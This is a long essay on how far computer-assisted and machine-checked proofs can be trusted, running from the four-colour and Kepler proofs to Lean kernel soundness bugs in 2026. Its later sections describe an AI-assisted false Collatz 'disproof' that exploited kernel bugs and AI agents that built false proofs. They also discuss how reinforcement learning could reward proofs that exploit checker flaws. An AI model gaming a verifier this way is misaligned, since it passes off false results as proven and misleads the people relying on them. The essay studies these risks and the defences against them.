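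Edward Swart (1980), who had been working towards a proof of the theorem with Allaire, thought it reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, no matter how people arrive at them. The theorem may be a priori in this sense even if nobody's knowledge of it is, because a fact that someone could in principle establish by reasoning alone may still be one that everybody has learned from a machine. Swart also made a more useful proposal, for a category between conjecture and theorem. Putting the four-colour theorem there in 1977 would have warned anyone who wanted to build on it that the proof, though probably right, had been through few independent checks.

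Dag Prawitz, writing much later, agrees with Tymoczko that a proof involving a big computation gives only a posteriori knowledge, but disagrees about how certain the theorem is. He thinks a computer's report of having found a proof may deserve more trust than a person's. Of these replies, his fits the history best, because by 2005 the evidence for the four-colour theorem was partly empirical and also better than the evidence for most theorems whose proofs a single referee has read.

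### Burge on computers and memory

Tyler Burge, whose Acceptance Principle gives people a default right to believe what others tell them, rejected even the claim that we know the theorem a posteriori. Duede and Davey (2024) explain and defend his argument, which starts with the case of memory, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*.

In the middle of a proof, a mathematician remembers that she proved a lemma that morning, and uses it. It would be odd to say that she has experimented on her brain, or that her theorem depends on a premise about how reliable her memory is. If it did, mathematical papers would have to discuss their authors' memories. Burge says that she infers the theorem from the reasoning she remembers, not from the fact that she remembers it. He calls memory a *rational resource*, which people may rely on without testing it first unless they have a reason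 to doubt it. Trusting a thermometer is different because it goes beyond reasoning.

Burge counts Appel and Haken's computer as a rational resource too, because it carried out their reasoning, only faster. They had to test the machine to make sure it was doing this. On Burge's view, those tests do not become premises in the proof, any more than an eye test becomes a premise for someone who reads a proof with glasses.

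The weak point in Burge's position is the condition about doubt. In 1971 Heesch's list had been wrong about the one configuration on which everything depended, and five years later there were real reasons to have doubts about a program that few people had examined. Burge can answer that checking removes such doubts without becoming part of the grounds for the theorem. That answer is consistent, but it makes little difference to someone deciding whether to cite the theorem, because a cautious mathematician in 1977 would have wanted the same checks either way.

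### Programs that nobody can follow

Duede and Davey think Burge's defence depends on Appel and Haken having understood their program. They knew the procedure it followed and could see how the code carried it out, so they could in principle say at any moment which case the computer was examining and how. Duede and Davey call such a process *mathematically transparent*. (They describe the program as testing whether 1,834 graphs were four-colourable. In fact it tested whether configurations were reducible, but their argument works just as well for that.)

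A trained neural network is not transparent in this way. Programmers understand how it was trained and can print out all the numbers inside it, but in general they cannot state the rules by which it turns a question into an answer. Burge considered a human equivalent, a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody understands. The genius's past success might give others good inductive grounds for belief, but Duede and Davey do not count such belief as mathematical knowledge.

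In one thought experiment, a network learns from examples to tell whether a graph is four-colourable, has never been wrong in tests, and approves every graph that a proof needs. Mathematicians would then have a strong inductive reason to believe the theorem, but the network would not have done their reasoning for them.

To get around the problem, Duede and Davey propose having the AI write a formal proof, then checking it with a transparent proof checker. The checker does what a person checking the proof would do, so if the proof passes, we know a priori that a correct proof exists.

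Their distinction is useful even to someone who does not care whether knowledge is a priori. The graphs that matter in a proof may be unlike those on which people tested the network, in which case a perfect record on ordinary graphs is weak evidence. Someone who reads a transparent program can see that it treats unusual cases the same way as the others. But a process is transparent only to people who have studied it. Appel and Haken understood their program, while most people who cited the theorem had never looked at it and relied on testimony, as they would with an opaque machine. They benefited from its transparency because other experts could write the program again.

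In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result than the original theorem. Earlier proofs found one place where a map can be simplified. Their proof shows that the number of such places grows in proportion to the size of the map, which lets a computer colour large maps much faster. They use more than 8,200 configurations, and their programs sort over 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods into groups that a 256-core computer can work through in a couple of hours.

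This proof has no formal version. Inoue and colleagues say that one would require an accepted formal account of the programming language C++, and that their calculation is much bigger than Gonthier's. They have published the code and a detailed description of each algorithm so that readers can check one against the other. They also used Google's AI model Gemini to check both, but note that this does not guarantee correctness.

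Gemini's approval is inductive evidence, and its value depends on how often the model catches mistakes in programs like these. Anyone can download and run the code, but that would repeat any mistake the programmers made. A new program written from the published description would be a better test, as it was for the 1997 proof. The older proofs cannot replace that test, because they prove only that four colours are enough, and the faster colouring method relies on the stronger result.

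## The Kepler conjecture and the referees who could not finish

In 1998 Thomas Hales, the mathematician who had wondered whether he could cite Almgren's 1,728 pages, announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which was almost four centuries old. His proof was even harder to check than Almgren's. He and his student Samuel Ferguson had used computers for much of the work. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who gave up after four years and reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct.

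### What Kepler conjectured

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. This arrangement is now called the face-centred cubic packing, and its balls fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Infinitely many other arrangements are equally dense, because each layer can sit in either of two sets of hollows in the layer below. Carl Friedrich Gauss knew that the pyramid is the densest packing whose centres form a regular lattice, but it was difficult to rule out a denser irregular one.

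To define density in infinite space, give each ball a radius of 1 and count the centres that lie less than r from a fixed point. The conjecture then says that for every packing there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, the count is at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

The second term allows for balls that stick out past the edge of the region, and it matters less and less as r grows.

Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang of Berkeley claimed a proof. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls publishing explicit counterexamples to Hsiang's work in 1994, and says that the field was "toxic" for a few years until the debate went his way. Hales was a rival, so his opinion alone would not have counted for much, but other experts could check his counterexamples without trusting him. The affair gave referees good reason to be strict with whoever claimed a proof next.

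### From infinitely many balls to a finite list

An obvious approach is to give each ball a cell containing all the points closer to its centre than to any other ball's centre. The conjecture would follow at once if no cell could be smaller than those in the orange stack, but a regular dodecahedral cell is smaller. A ball fills about 75.5% of it, compared with 74.0% of a cell in the stack. Regular dodecahedra cannot fill space without gaps, so small cells must have larger ones nearby, and a proof has to account for how the larger cells offset the smaller ones.

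In 1953 László Fejes Tóth proposed combining each cell with the cells around it, and he later suggested using a computer. Hales's *Sphere Packings I* instead divides space into clusters called stars and gives each star a score related to its density. If no star can score higher than the stars in the orange stack, the conjecture is true. Like discharging in the four-colour proof, this replaces a question about the whole arrangement with one about a small neighbourhood.

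A later version of the proof uses a local claim that is easier to state. For any ball of radius 1, each neighbour whose centre is within 2.52 of the ball's own centre is given a value. A neighbour that touches the ball, at distance 2, counts as 1, and one at distance 2.52 counts as 0. The value falls steadily in between, so a neighbour at 2.26 counts as a half. The claim is that these values never add up to more than 12. In the orange stack, every ball touches twelve others, so the total is exactly 12.

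This still leaves infinitely many arrangements, because the balls can shift slightly. Both versions of the proof deal with them in the same way:

1. Suppose that some arrangement breaks the bound. Draw a graph with a dot for each neighbouring ball and lines joining certain dots whose balls are close together.
2. Prove that the graph must satisfy a long list of conditions. Hales calls such graphs *tame*. A program then lists all of them, and the list of 1998 had over 5,000.
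3. For each graph, write down the conditions on distances and angles that real balls would have to meet. These are hard to solve directly, so replace them with simpler, linear ones. For example, suppose that x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Write y for x². Then y is at least 4, so x + y is at least 6, which contradicts the first condition. A standard method called linear programming finds such contradictions automatically.
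4. If the linear conditions don't contradict one another, split the problem into cases and try each case again.

When every graph on the list has turned out to be impossible, no counterexample is left.

The argument also depends on about a thousand inequalities, most with up to six variables. The computer proves them by *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it, so rounding cannot cause a mistake. Suppose we want to show that x − arctan x is positive for x between 1 and 2. Since x is at least 1 and arctan x is at most 1.11, the difference is at least −0.11, which does not prove that it is positive. If we cut the range at 1.5, the difference is at least 0.01 in the lower half and 0.39 in the upper half, so it is always positive. Hales and Ferguson used a more refined method that needs fewer cuts, and each wrote a separate program so that they could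 compare the results.

The written argument was 250 to 300 pages long. Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, counts about 40,000 lines of code, and the code and data together took up more than three gigabytes.

### Four years of refereeing

The *Annals* had invited Hales to submit the paper. Rachel Thomas's *Welcome to the maths lab* (2004) reports a talk in which Robert MacPherson, one of the editors, said the journal had hoped to build confidence in computer-assisted proofs by verifying this one completely. Gábor Fejes Tóth, László's son, led the referees, who began in 1999. While they worked, a colleague of Hales told the University Times, a Pittsburgh campus newspaper, that Hales "apparently" had the proof completely correct.

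MacPherson summarized the result as "We failed." The referees had found that "everywhere they looked it was just as Hales said", but they could not check the whole proof. MacPherson borrowed the writer Ian Stewart's comparison of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to *War and Peace* and Hales's proof to a telephone directory.

In *Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture*, a July 2003 post to a mailing list for logicians, Urquhart (2003) reported a rumour that all the referees had given up. He also quoted an earlier message, according to which the *Annals* had accepted Hales's paper "with an asterisk".

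In 2005 the *Annals* published a version of about 120 pages. The full proof appeared in another journal in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales submitted it. The editors also adopted a general policy, which is on Annals of Mathematics' *Editorial Board* page. Referees check the human part of a computer-assisted proof in the usual way, but they might not check the computer part line by line. They examine how its authors guarded against error, for example by using interval arithmetic against rounding errors and repeated runs against hardware faults. The authors submit their code, documentation and output, which the journal keeps on its website.

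The policy also recommends "surveyable" code, by which the editors mean code that an interested person can readily see is "essentially operating as claimed". This standard is much weaker than an end-to-end check. Thomas reports that the journal had decided to treat such calculations rather like experiments, and hoped that others would prove the same theorems by different methods.

### What 99 percent could mean

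Fejes Tóth was reporting how sure the referees were that the proof was correct, after they had checked part of it. Their figure can hardly have been about the conjecture alone, since nearly everyone already believed it.

The referees could not have reached 99% confidence just by testing a random sample. Suppose there is a 10% chance that exactly one of a thousand inequalities is false. If the referees check some at random, make no mistakes and find nothing wrong, they must check about 910 before the chance that one is false drops to 1%. Their confidence must have rested largely on their judgement that the method was sound and its authors careful. Jeffrey Lagarias, quoted by Hales, Adams and colleagues (2017) in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, wrote that the reviewers came away strongly convinced of the "essential correctness" of the approach, a phrase that leaves room for repairable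 mistakes.

Adams considers the verdict very unusual, because journals normally publish only proofs that their referees are 100% certain about. Greiffenhagen's interviews suggest that this is an ideal that refereeing often falls short of. A referee who spends ten hours on a paper and takes half of it on trust has no good reason to be even 99% certain. The Kepler referees probably had better grounds for confidence than most referees, and they were unusual mainly in saying how much doubt remained.

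Zeilberger (2010), in *Opinion 112*, complains of a double standard. The *Annals* hesitated for years over Hales's proof, but took only a couple of months to accept a human-written proof by Daniel Biss, in which Nikolai Mnev later found a serious flaw. The case shows that the journal's ordinary review could pass, without a disclaimer, a worse proof than Hales's, which did not pass. But one bad paper does not establish Zeilberger's larger claim that computer-assisted proofs are typically more certain than human ones.

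Appointing more referees would not have removed the last 1% of doubt. A thirteenth referee would have faced the same three gigabytes and left much of it unread. Rerunning the programs would have repeated any mistake in the code. A clearer manuscript would have made the referees' work less miserable, though perhaps not shorter. When Hales later rewrote the text in more detail, it grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000.

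### Flyspeck

In January 2003 Hales announced that he would produce a formal proof of the conjecture. He called the project Flyspeck, from the initials FPK, and admits that he began it out of frustration, to get around the referees. He expected it to take about 20 years of work in total, and according to Adams it did.

The team formalized a revised version of the 1998 proof. Hales had rebuilt it around a new way of dividing up space that Christian Marchal introduced in 2007, which made the written argument much shorter but the calculations longer. The team broke the text into about 700 lemmas. Adams says Hales offered a cash bounty for a formal proof of each lemma and would consider contributions from anyone. Hales could rerun a stranger's proof in the proof assistant before accepting it, whereas Hardwig's physicists had to trust their collaborators' competence.

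Flyspeck's members announced on 10 August 2014 that they had finished. They had used two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle.

| Part of the proof | Proof assistant | What it checked | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written argument | HOL Light | The conjecture follows from the three calculations | about 5 hours |
| Tame graphs | Isabelle | A list of 18,762 graphs is complete | less than a day |
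| Linear programs | HOL Light | All 43,078 cases are impossible | about 15 hours |
| Inequalities | HOL Light | Several hundred inequalities, cut into more than 23,000 pieces | about 5,000 processor hours |

The team proved that the program listing the graphs could not miss any, and then ran it. HOL Light proved the results of the other two calculations itself, so nobody had to trust the 1998 programs. Checking the inequalities this way was very slow, because HOL Light had to prove every addition and multiplication as a small theorem. Microsoft's cloud computers finished the inequalities in less than a week, and a second run at Radboud University in the Netherlands gave identical results.

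### What the formal proof found

Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious was in the "main estimate", the hardest part of the original text, and several members of the team published a repair in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009). Rachel Thomas had reported that the referees successfully checked the theoretical part. The worst known error was therefore in the written argument, which referees are supposed to be able to check, although most of the worry had been about the code.

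The program that listed the tame graphs also had a bug that made it mishandle certain symmetries. The 1998 calculation never reached the faulty lines, so its output was correct, but the same bug made an early draft of the new proof miss two graphs. Comparing the 1998 output with a correct list would not have exposed the bug.

The proof did contain mistakes, so the referees were wrong if they meant that it had none. Lagarias's description better fits the claim that the approach worked and any mistakes could be repaired, which was correct. Still, one success cannot show whether 99% was the right figure, since a proof that deserved only 90% confidence would probably have turned out well too.

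The 1998 proof itself has still not been formally checked. Hales and colleagues formalised a different version, which confirmed the theorem and the general strategy, so they say they cannot call the original text free of error or its programs free of bugs. The formalisation also did not make the theorem easier to understand. A reader can see why it is enough to eliminate a finite list of graphs, but no one has found a simple reason why every graph on the list fails.

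### Who checked the formal proof

The proof of the whole theorem is spread across many computer runs. In its main session, HOL Light proved that the conjecture holds *if* the list of graphs is complete and the inequalities are true. About 600 separate sessions proved the inequalities, and a modified copy of HOL Light combined the results after confirming that they all used the same definitions.

The list of graphs was harder to connect. It was proved complete in Isabelle, but the team translated that statement into HOL Light by hand and added it as an assumption. Hales calls this translation the "weakest link" in the project. The team only had to copy definitions, not do any mathematics, so a mistake is unlikely. But if they made one, the conjecture would not follow even if both programs were right, much as two sound articles on finite groups may fail to fit together.

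Adams published a partial audit in 2016. It replayed the written argument, about 1.3 billion basic steps, in a separate proof assistant called HOL Zero. The replay took around six hours and produced the same theorem with no extra axioms. The audit did not cover the three large calculations. Adams had worked on Flyspeck and acknowledges that the audit was therefore not independent.

According to Hales, the team, Josef Urban and an anonymous referee for the 2017 paper have each rerun every part of the proof. Urban is one of that paper's authors, so the referee is the only clear outsider. Adams warns that rerunning a formal proof is not the same as auditing it, because someone can watch the output scroll past without checking whether the final theorem is the right one.

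These weaknesses are real, but they are much smaller than the problem the twelve referees could not overcome. The referees could not examine three gigabytes of code and data, but a trained user of both proof assistants can compare two statements of one theorem. The remaining doubt is mostly about a few definitions, one translation and the proof assistants themselves.

### Before and after 2014

Before Flyspeck, people tended to describe the proof by what it lacked. Davies (2006), in *Full proof?*, wrote that the *Annals* had accepted a paper it could not fully confirm, and argued that mathematicians would have to get used to proofs that only computers can check. By contrast, the announcement of the 2017 paper, *Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017), says without qualification that the paper settles the problem.

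Many people now date the proof to 1998. Buzzard (2022), in *What is the point of computers?*, and Hales and colleagues both write that Hales and Ferguson proved the conjecture that year. It is fair to credit Hales and Ferguson, since their strategy worked, but the date makes the referees look fussier than they were, because nobody in 2003 knew that the main estimate contained an error, or that the error could be repaired.

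Standards for other computer-assisted proofs changed less. The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) say that independent researchers should be able to examine all relevant calculations, but let each research community set its own standards.

Most mathematicians had paid little attention to formal proofs. In his 2022 lecture *The rise of formalism in mathematics*, Buzzard lists several completed by 2013, including those of the four-colour theorem and the Feit–Thompson theorem on groups of odd order, and notes "very little reaction from the mathematics community". He thinks the formal proof of Feit–Thompson did little to establish that the theorem was true, because experts had been sure of it since the 1960s. The Kepler conjecture made a better case for formal proof, because its referees had openly said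 that they could not finish checking the proof they were given. Buzzard, a number theorist, heard Hales tell the story in Cambridge in 2017 and within a few months was formalising modern algebraic geometry in Lean with a group of undergraduates.

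## How proof-checking programs earn trust and how they fail

Hales could offer strangers a bounty for pieces of the Flyspeck proof because HOL Light would reject an invalid piece, whoever sent it. Most of a proof assistant is tools for writing proofs, and these don't have to be reliable. A *tactic*, for example, is a program that searches for the next few steps. It may try a thousand approaches or query an AI model, but the kernel checks every step it produces. A faulty tactic only wastes its user's time. Anyone relying on Axiom's 43.1 million lines therefore has to trust a kernel of several thousand lines, the definitions, and the statement of the theorem.

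### Two designs

Robin Milner's first proof assistant, built at Stanford in 1972, stored every proof in full. It ran on a computer that dozens of researchers shared and that could address little more than a megabyte, so proofs soon filled the memory. Milner decided that the next version would keep the theorems and discard the proof steps (Paulson, 2022, *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*).

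This is safe because the program has a special data type for theorems, and only the kernel can create theorems of that type. For example, one kernel function might take the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and return the theorem "B". If the two theorems it receives don't match this pattern, it returns an error. Tactics can call such functions in any order, but they have no other way to make a theorem, so every theorem in the program follows from the axioms. HOL Light and Isabelle work like this.

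Rocq and Lean follow a different design, named after the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. They store the complete low-level proof so that a separately written program, called an *independent checker*, can check it again. A reader who distrusts Lean's developers can write such a checker and then has to trust only that program and the logic.

Milner's design discards the steps of a proof, so a sceptic has nothing to recheck. A program can record the steps as they happen, which is how Adams replayed the written part of Flyspeck in HOL Zero, but the recording takes up the space that Milner wanted to save. Paulson notes that both designs ignore the script the author wrote. He wants scripts to be legible as well, since a second program will not reassure a mathematician who distrusts computers.

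### What is left to trust

A perfect kernel is useless if the logic it enforces is contradictory, because anything follows from a contradiction. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro related Lean's logic to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ZFC stays consistent when one adds infinitely many *strongly inaccessible cardinals*, infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove the stronger result that Lean and this extended ZFC have the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Set theorists have worked with such cardinals for decades without finding a contradiction, so the logic is probably the safest layer.

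Those results are about the logic on paper. The kernel is a C++ program meant to implement that logic, and it could contain a *soundness bug*, a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. According to Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, in its entire release history. Rocq, which has a more complicated kernel, had such bugs periodically.

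The kernel also depends on a compiler, which translates its source code into machine instructions, and on a *runtime*, which manages its memory. All of these run on an operating system and hardware. Carneiro gave a similar list for compiled Lean programs in the Lean community's chat archive in 2023. These layers have bugs too. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* reported a memory bug in Lean's runtime, on which every Lean proof depends.

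### Thompson's regress

In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how someone could tamper with a compiler so that it adds a back door whenever it compiles a certain program. The altered compiler also adds the same tampering to any new copy of the compiler it compiles, so the source code of both programs looks clean. Lean is an obvious setting for this trick. According to slides by Leonardo de Moura, its chief architect, Lean's compiler has been written in Lean since 2025 and compiles itself, while the kernel and runtime are still in C and C++ and need other compilers.

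DeMillo and Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 attack on program verification, apply Thompson's point to AI-written proofs in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They argue that to accept such a proof, a mathematician must trust the AI model's reasoning, its translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel, and the operating system. In their view, formal checking hides the need for trust but does not remove it.

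The AI's reasoning does not belong on that list. If the model reasoned badly, the kernel should reject the result, and a bad translation is dangerous only when it affects the definitions or the statement. The other items do belong, and adding another checking program cannot remove all of them, because that program also needs a machine to run on.

But the regress proves less than DeMillo and Lipton want. Nobody can check a proof without trusting something, as Detlefsen and Luker pointed out about calculations on paper, but that doesn't make everything we trust equally doubtful or mean that it will all fail at once. A tampered compiler would have to recognise the kernel and make it accept chosen falsehoods while behaving normally on everything else. Someone could expose this by building the kernel with a different compiler, or by running a checker written in another language, unless the same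 person had tampered with the alternative too. Accidental faults are easier to deal with, since a hardware error is unlikely to recur on another machine and produce the same wrong verdict.

The regress can also end in a program that people can read. Jared Davis's *A self-verifying theorem prover* (2009) begins with a checker, Level 1, that accepts only the most primitive steps. Davis made it simple enough for the "ordinary, social process" to establish that it works. Level 2 accepts somewhat larger steps, and so on up to Level 11, with proofs of correctness leading back to Level 1. The arrangement therefore rests on the kind of human scrutiny that DeMillo and Lipton defended in 1979.

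### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, Lean's main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never hold. A kernel that accepts a proof of `False` will accept a proof of anything, so the "disproof" had nothing to do with the conjecture. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan reported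 the bug, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

The false proof needed two separate bugs. Lean's kernel left out a check in its handling of one complicated kind of definition. Nanoda made that check but left out an unrelated one, a bug that Jeremy Chen had already reported and an update had fixed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still work, as long as people keep both programs up to date.

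DeMillo and Lipton blame nanoda's failure on "shared architectural blind spots", but de Moura's account contradicts this. Their phrase fits a different checker, Carneiro's lean4lean. Carneiro had copied the relevant part of its design from the official kernel, along with the bug. Because of this correlated error, agreement between those two programs was much weaker evidence that a proof was correct than agreement between either of them and an up-to-date nanoda.

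*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), an essay about a bet on Lean's security, explains that Kumar used the bug "cheekily" to promote his company. The company relies on Candle, a version of HOL Light that Kumar helped to write and that comes with a proof of its own correctness. The disproof did not fool people for long, since anyone who reviewed the file could see that it was cheating, and so could Anthropic's AI model Claude. The episode showed that the kernel had a hole, but it was a poor test of whether experts would miss a well-hidden one.

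### Was the second checker worth having?

Paulson, who created Isabelle, thought the episode counted against stored proofs. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he was "not aware of a single instance" in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

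He added that the burden of storing proofs as a backup had caused the failure. In his view, the systems that store proofs are also the ones that build complicated features into the kernel, such as the kind of definition involved in the Collatz bug. HOL Light and Isabelle construct such definitions from a few simple principles. This is laborious, but the constructions lie outside the kernel, so a mistake in them cannot produce a contradiction.

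Paulson published this on 30 July. Two days later de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to examine Lean's kernel and had found several more bugs. Nanoda caught all of them.

This is the kind of instance Paulson had not seen, but the details make it less impressive than it sounds. De Moura lists six fixes for these mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the notes for the release that contained the fixes, classes three of the mistakes as soundness bugs and a fourth as a possible one. Most could do harm only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel, so exporting the proof and running the official kernel on it separately would have defeated them. Only one of the six would have survived that separate check, and it is the clearest case of nanoda protecting users from something a second run of Lean's own kernel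 would have let through.

The search for flaws continued through August. One flaw was that the kernel reused earlier answers in a way that could make its verdict depend on what it had checked before. An OpenAI agent used this flaw to construct two different false proofs. The Lean Language Reference records that nanoda caught both. A new tool by Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the organisation that develops it, also caught both.

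Paulson's claim about the record is therefore out of date. However, these were deliberate attacks to find bugs, and nobody had submitted them as real theorems. They don't weaken his case for small kernels, and he may be right that someone who cares about soundness above all should choose HOL Light. He has also argued for years that soundness bugs matter less than other mistakes. In an exchange with Schmalz and Mark on the Isabelle mailing list, he wrote that he had never seen work spoilt by a soundness bug, but had seen many pieces spoilt by unrealistic models or wrong axioms.

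### Authors who only want acceptance

Paulson's experience came mostly from people who wanted their proofs to be right. Proof assistants developed among users who "typically act in good faith", as Tjark Weber put it in a mailing-list discussion with Makarius. An honest author who makes a mistake doesn't know where the kernel's bugs are and would have to be very unlucky to hit one.

An AI system may learn to exploit errors in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. Lean is attractive for *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at a task, because it can decide automatically whether a proof has succeeded. But a false proof that the kernel accepts earns the same reward as a real one. If such proofs are easier to produce than real ones, training will tend to reinforce them.

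Suppose a checker accepts one flawed proof in a million. It will almost certainly catch an author's single mistake, but a program that submits a million different flawed proofs has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. Adding a second checker with the same failure rate and unrelated bugs would cut that chance to about one in a million.

All this assumes that the program is guessing. A program that has found both bugs can write a proof that exploits both, as the Collatz file did, and then it doesn't help much that the bugs are unrelated. Multiplying small probabilities therefore gives far too much confidence against a deliberate attack. The risk depends on whether any single file can get past every checker at once, and on how hard such a file is to find.

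The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* calls a proof "honest" if the goal is a valid proof, even if the code contains mistakes, and "malicious" if the code is designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second class. In everyday work, the blue ticks that appear beside a theorem in the editor are enough. For a possibly malicious proof, the manual recommends Comparator, which runs the submitted code in a sandbox closed off from the rest of the computer. The user supplies the statement separately. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, Comparator then guarantees that the submission proves the same statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes the kernel's check. The user still has to trust the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware.

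So far the danger has been mostly theoretical. On 3 December, Breitner (2026) wrote in *Riemann con leche* that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. Almost a year earlier, Jason Rute had told the Lean community that AI systems rarely exploited Lean's quirks to make a bad proof look believable.

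Breitner is well placed to hear of such cases, so his remark is evidence, but it covers only attempts that somebody noticed and talked about. AI agents take cruder shortcuts without being told to, such as adding unproved assumptions, as Axiom's agents did. Looking for a bug in the kernel takes far more skill, and models may not have been good enough at it until 2026.

Max, who has worked in cybersecurity and formal methods, has bet $256 that within a year of September 2026 someone will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result. The proof must pass Comparator, and experts must take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. Either a bug in Lean or a mistake in the theorem's statement would count. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative, has bet against him.

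Max and Thomas both expect more soundness bugs and expect some AI to cheat. Max points out that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the bugs it reported by looking for them or found some because models cheated during training. Thomas thinks experts will detect a cheat quickly because exploits break easily. For example, if the bad definition from the Collatz file is written out as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Experts can also examine an exported proof without running any of the attacker's code.

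Thomas's argument seems right for proofs of ordinary size. It is weaker for a small exploit in a very large file, which worries Thomas too. Nobody is going to read tens of millions of lines in 48 hours, so experts would depend on automated tests and would have to think of the right ones.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

A checker that provably never accepts a false theorem would leave a cheating prover far fewer flaws to exploit. Breitner began working towards one on 30 July. His first idea was a checker that justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran, so that any particular proof it accepted would be known to be sound, even without a proof that the checker worked in general. Claude wrote the code to his instructions. The checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's community-reviewed library of definitions and theorems, but it was too slow for practical use.

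The attempt produced a tool that later caught both of the OpenAI agent's false proofs. It rebuilds Lean's complicated definitions from five basic ones and proves that the rebuilt versions behave as they should. This is close to the laborious construction that Paulson had recommended the week Breitner started.

Breitner's next checker, con-leche, comes with a general proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, that is, can be interpreted as a collection of true statements about sets. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False` if the set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. Lean began shipping with con-leche in October 2026, as de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*.

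The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. This avoids the circularity of trusting con-leche because it approved its own proof, which a faulty checker might also do. Some risk remains, because con-leche could be faulty if its correctness proof happens to depend on a bug in the kernel.

That risk is much smaller than the one it replaces. Without con-leche, every new proof is another opportunity to exploit the official kernel, whereas with it the kernel only has to be right about one fixed, public proof, which people can also check with nanoda. A bug in a part of the kernel that this proof doesn't use does no harm. The extra checks with nanoda are worth running because an AI wrote the proof, and AI systems had found ways past the kernel that summer. People also need to read the theorem to make sure it correctly describes the program and what "consistent" ought to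 mean.

The assumption about set theory cannot be removed, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that any proof that a full Lean checker is sound must assume something Lean cannot prove. The set theory assumption is close to one that many mathematicians already accept.

Con-leche could still give a wrong answer because of a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime. To guard against this, Breitner had an AI translate it into a Rust program called con-ron, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. The two programs use different compilers and runtimes, so the same low-level bug is unlikely to affect both. However, they would share any mistake in the algorithm or its specification. To guard against such mistakes, Lean also ships with the checkers nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command now runs all four on a project.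 Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection, though some may share code or ideas.

Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds. DeMillo and Lipton also warned that one undetected falsehood in a shared library could make everything built on it worthless. They are right about the logic, since a single false theorem could be used to prove anything. But when developers fix a bug in the checker, they can run the whole library through the corrected version and find any proof that depended on the bug. Readers who learn of an error in an old journal article have no comparable way to find the results that relied on it.

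The largest proofs are the hardest for people to read, and for now they are also the ones that the fewest people can recheck independently. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran out of memory trying to compile it, as he recounts on Xena. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura says the current method of rechecking with external kernels does not scale to projects of this size, and at least one Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines.

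## Whether the checked statement is the intended one

A proof can compile, pass every checker and still establish something other than what people think it does. On Xena, Buzzard gives a two-line Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, it asserts

`n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

or in words, "if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean compiles the definition anyway, because a false statement can be just as well formed as a true one.

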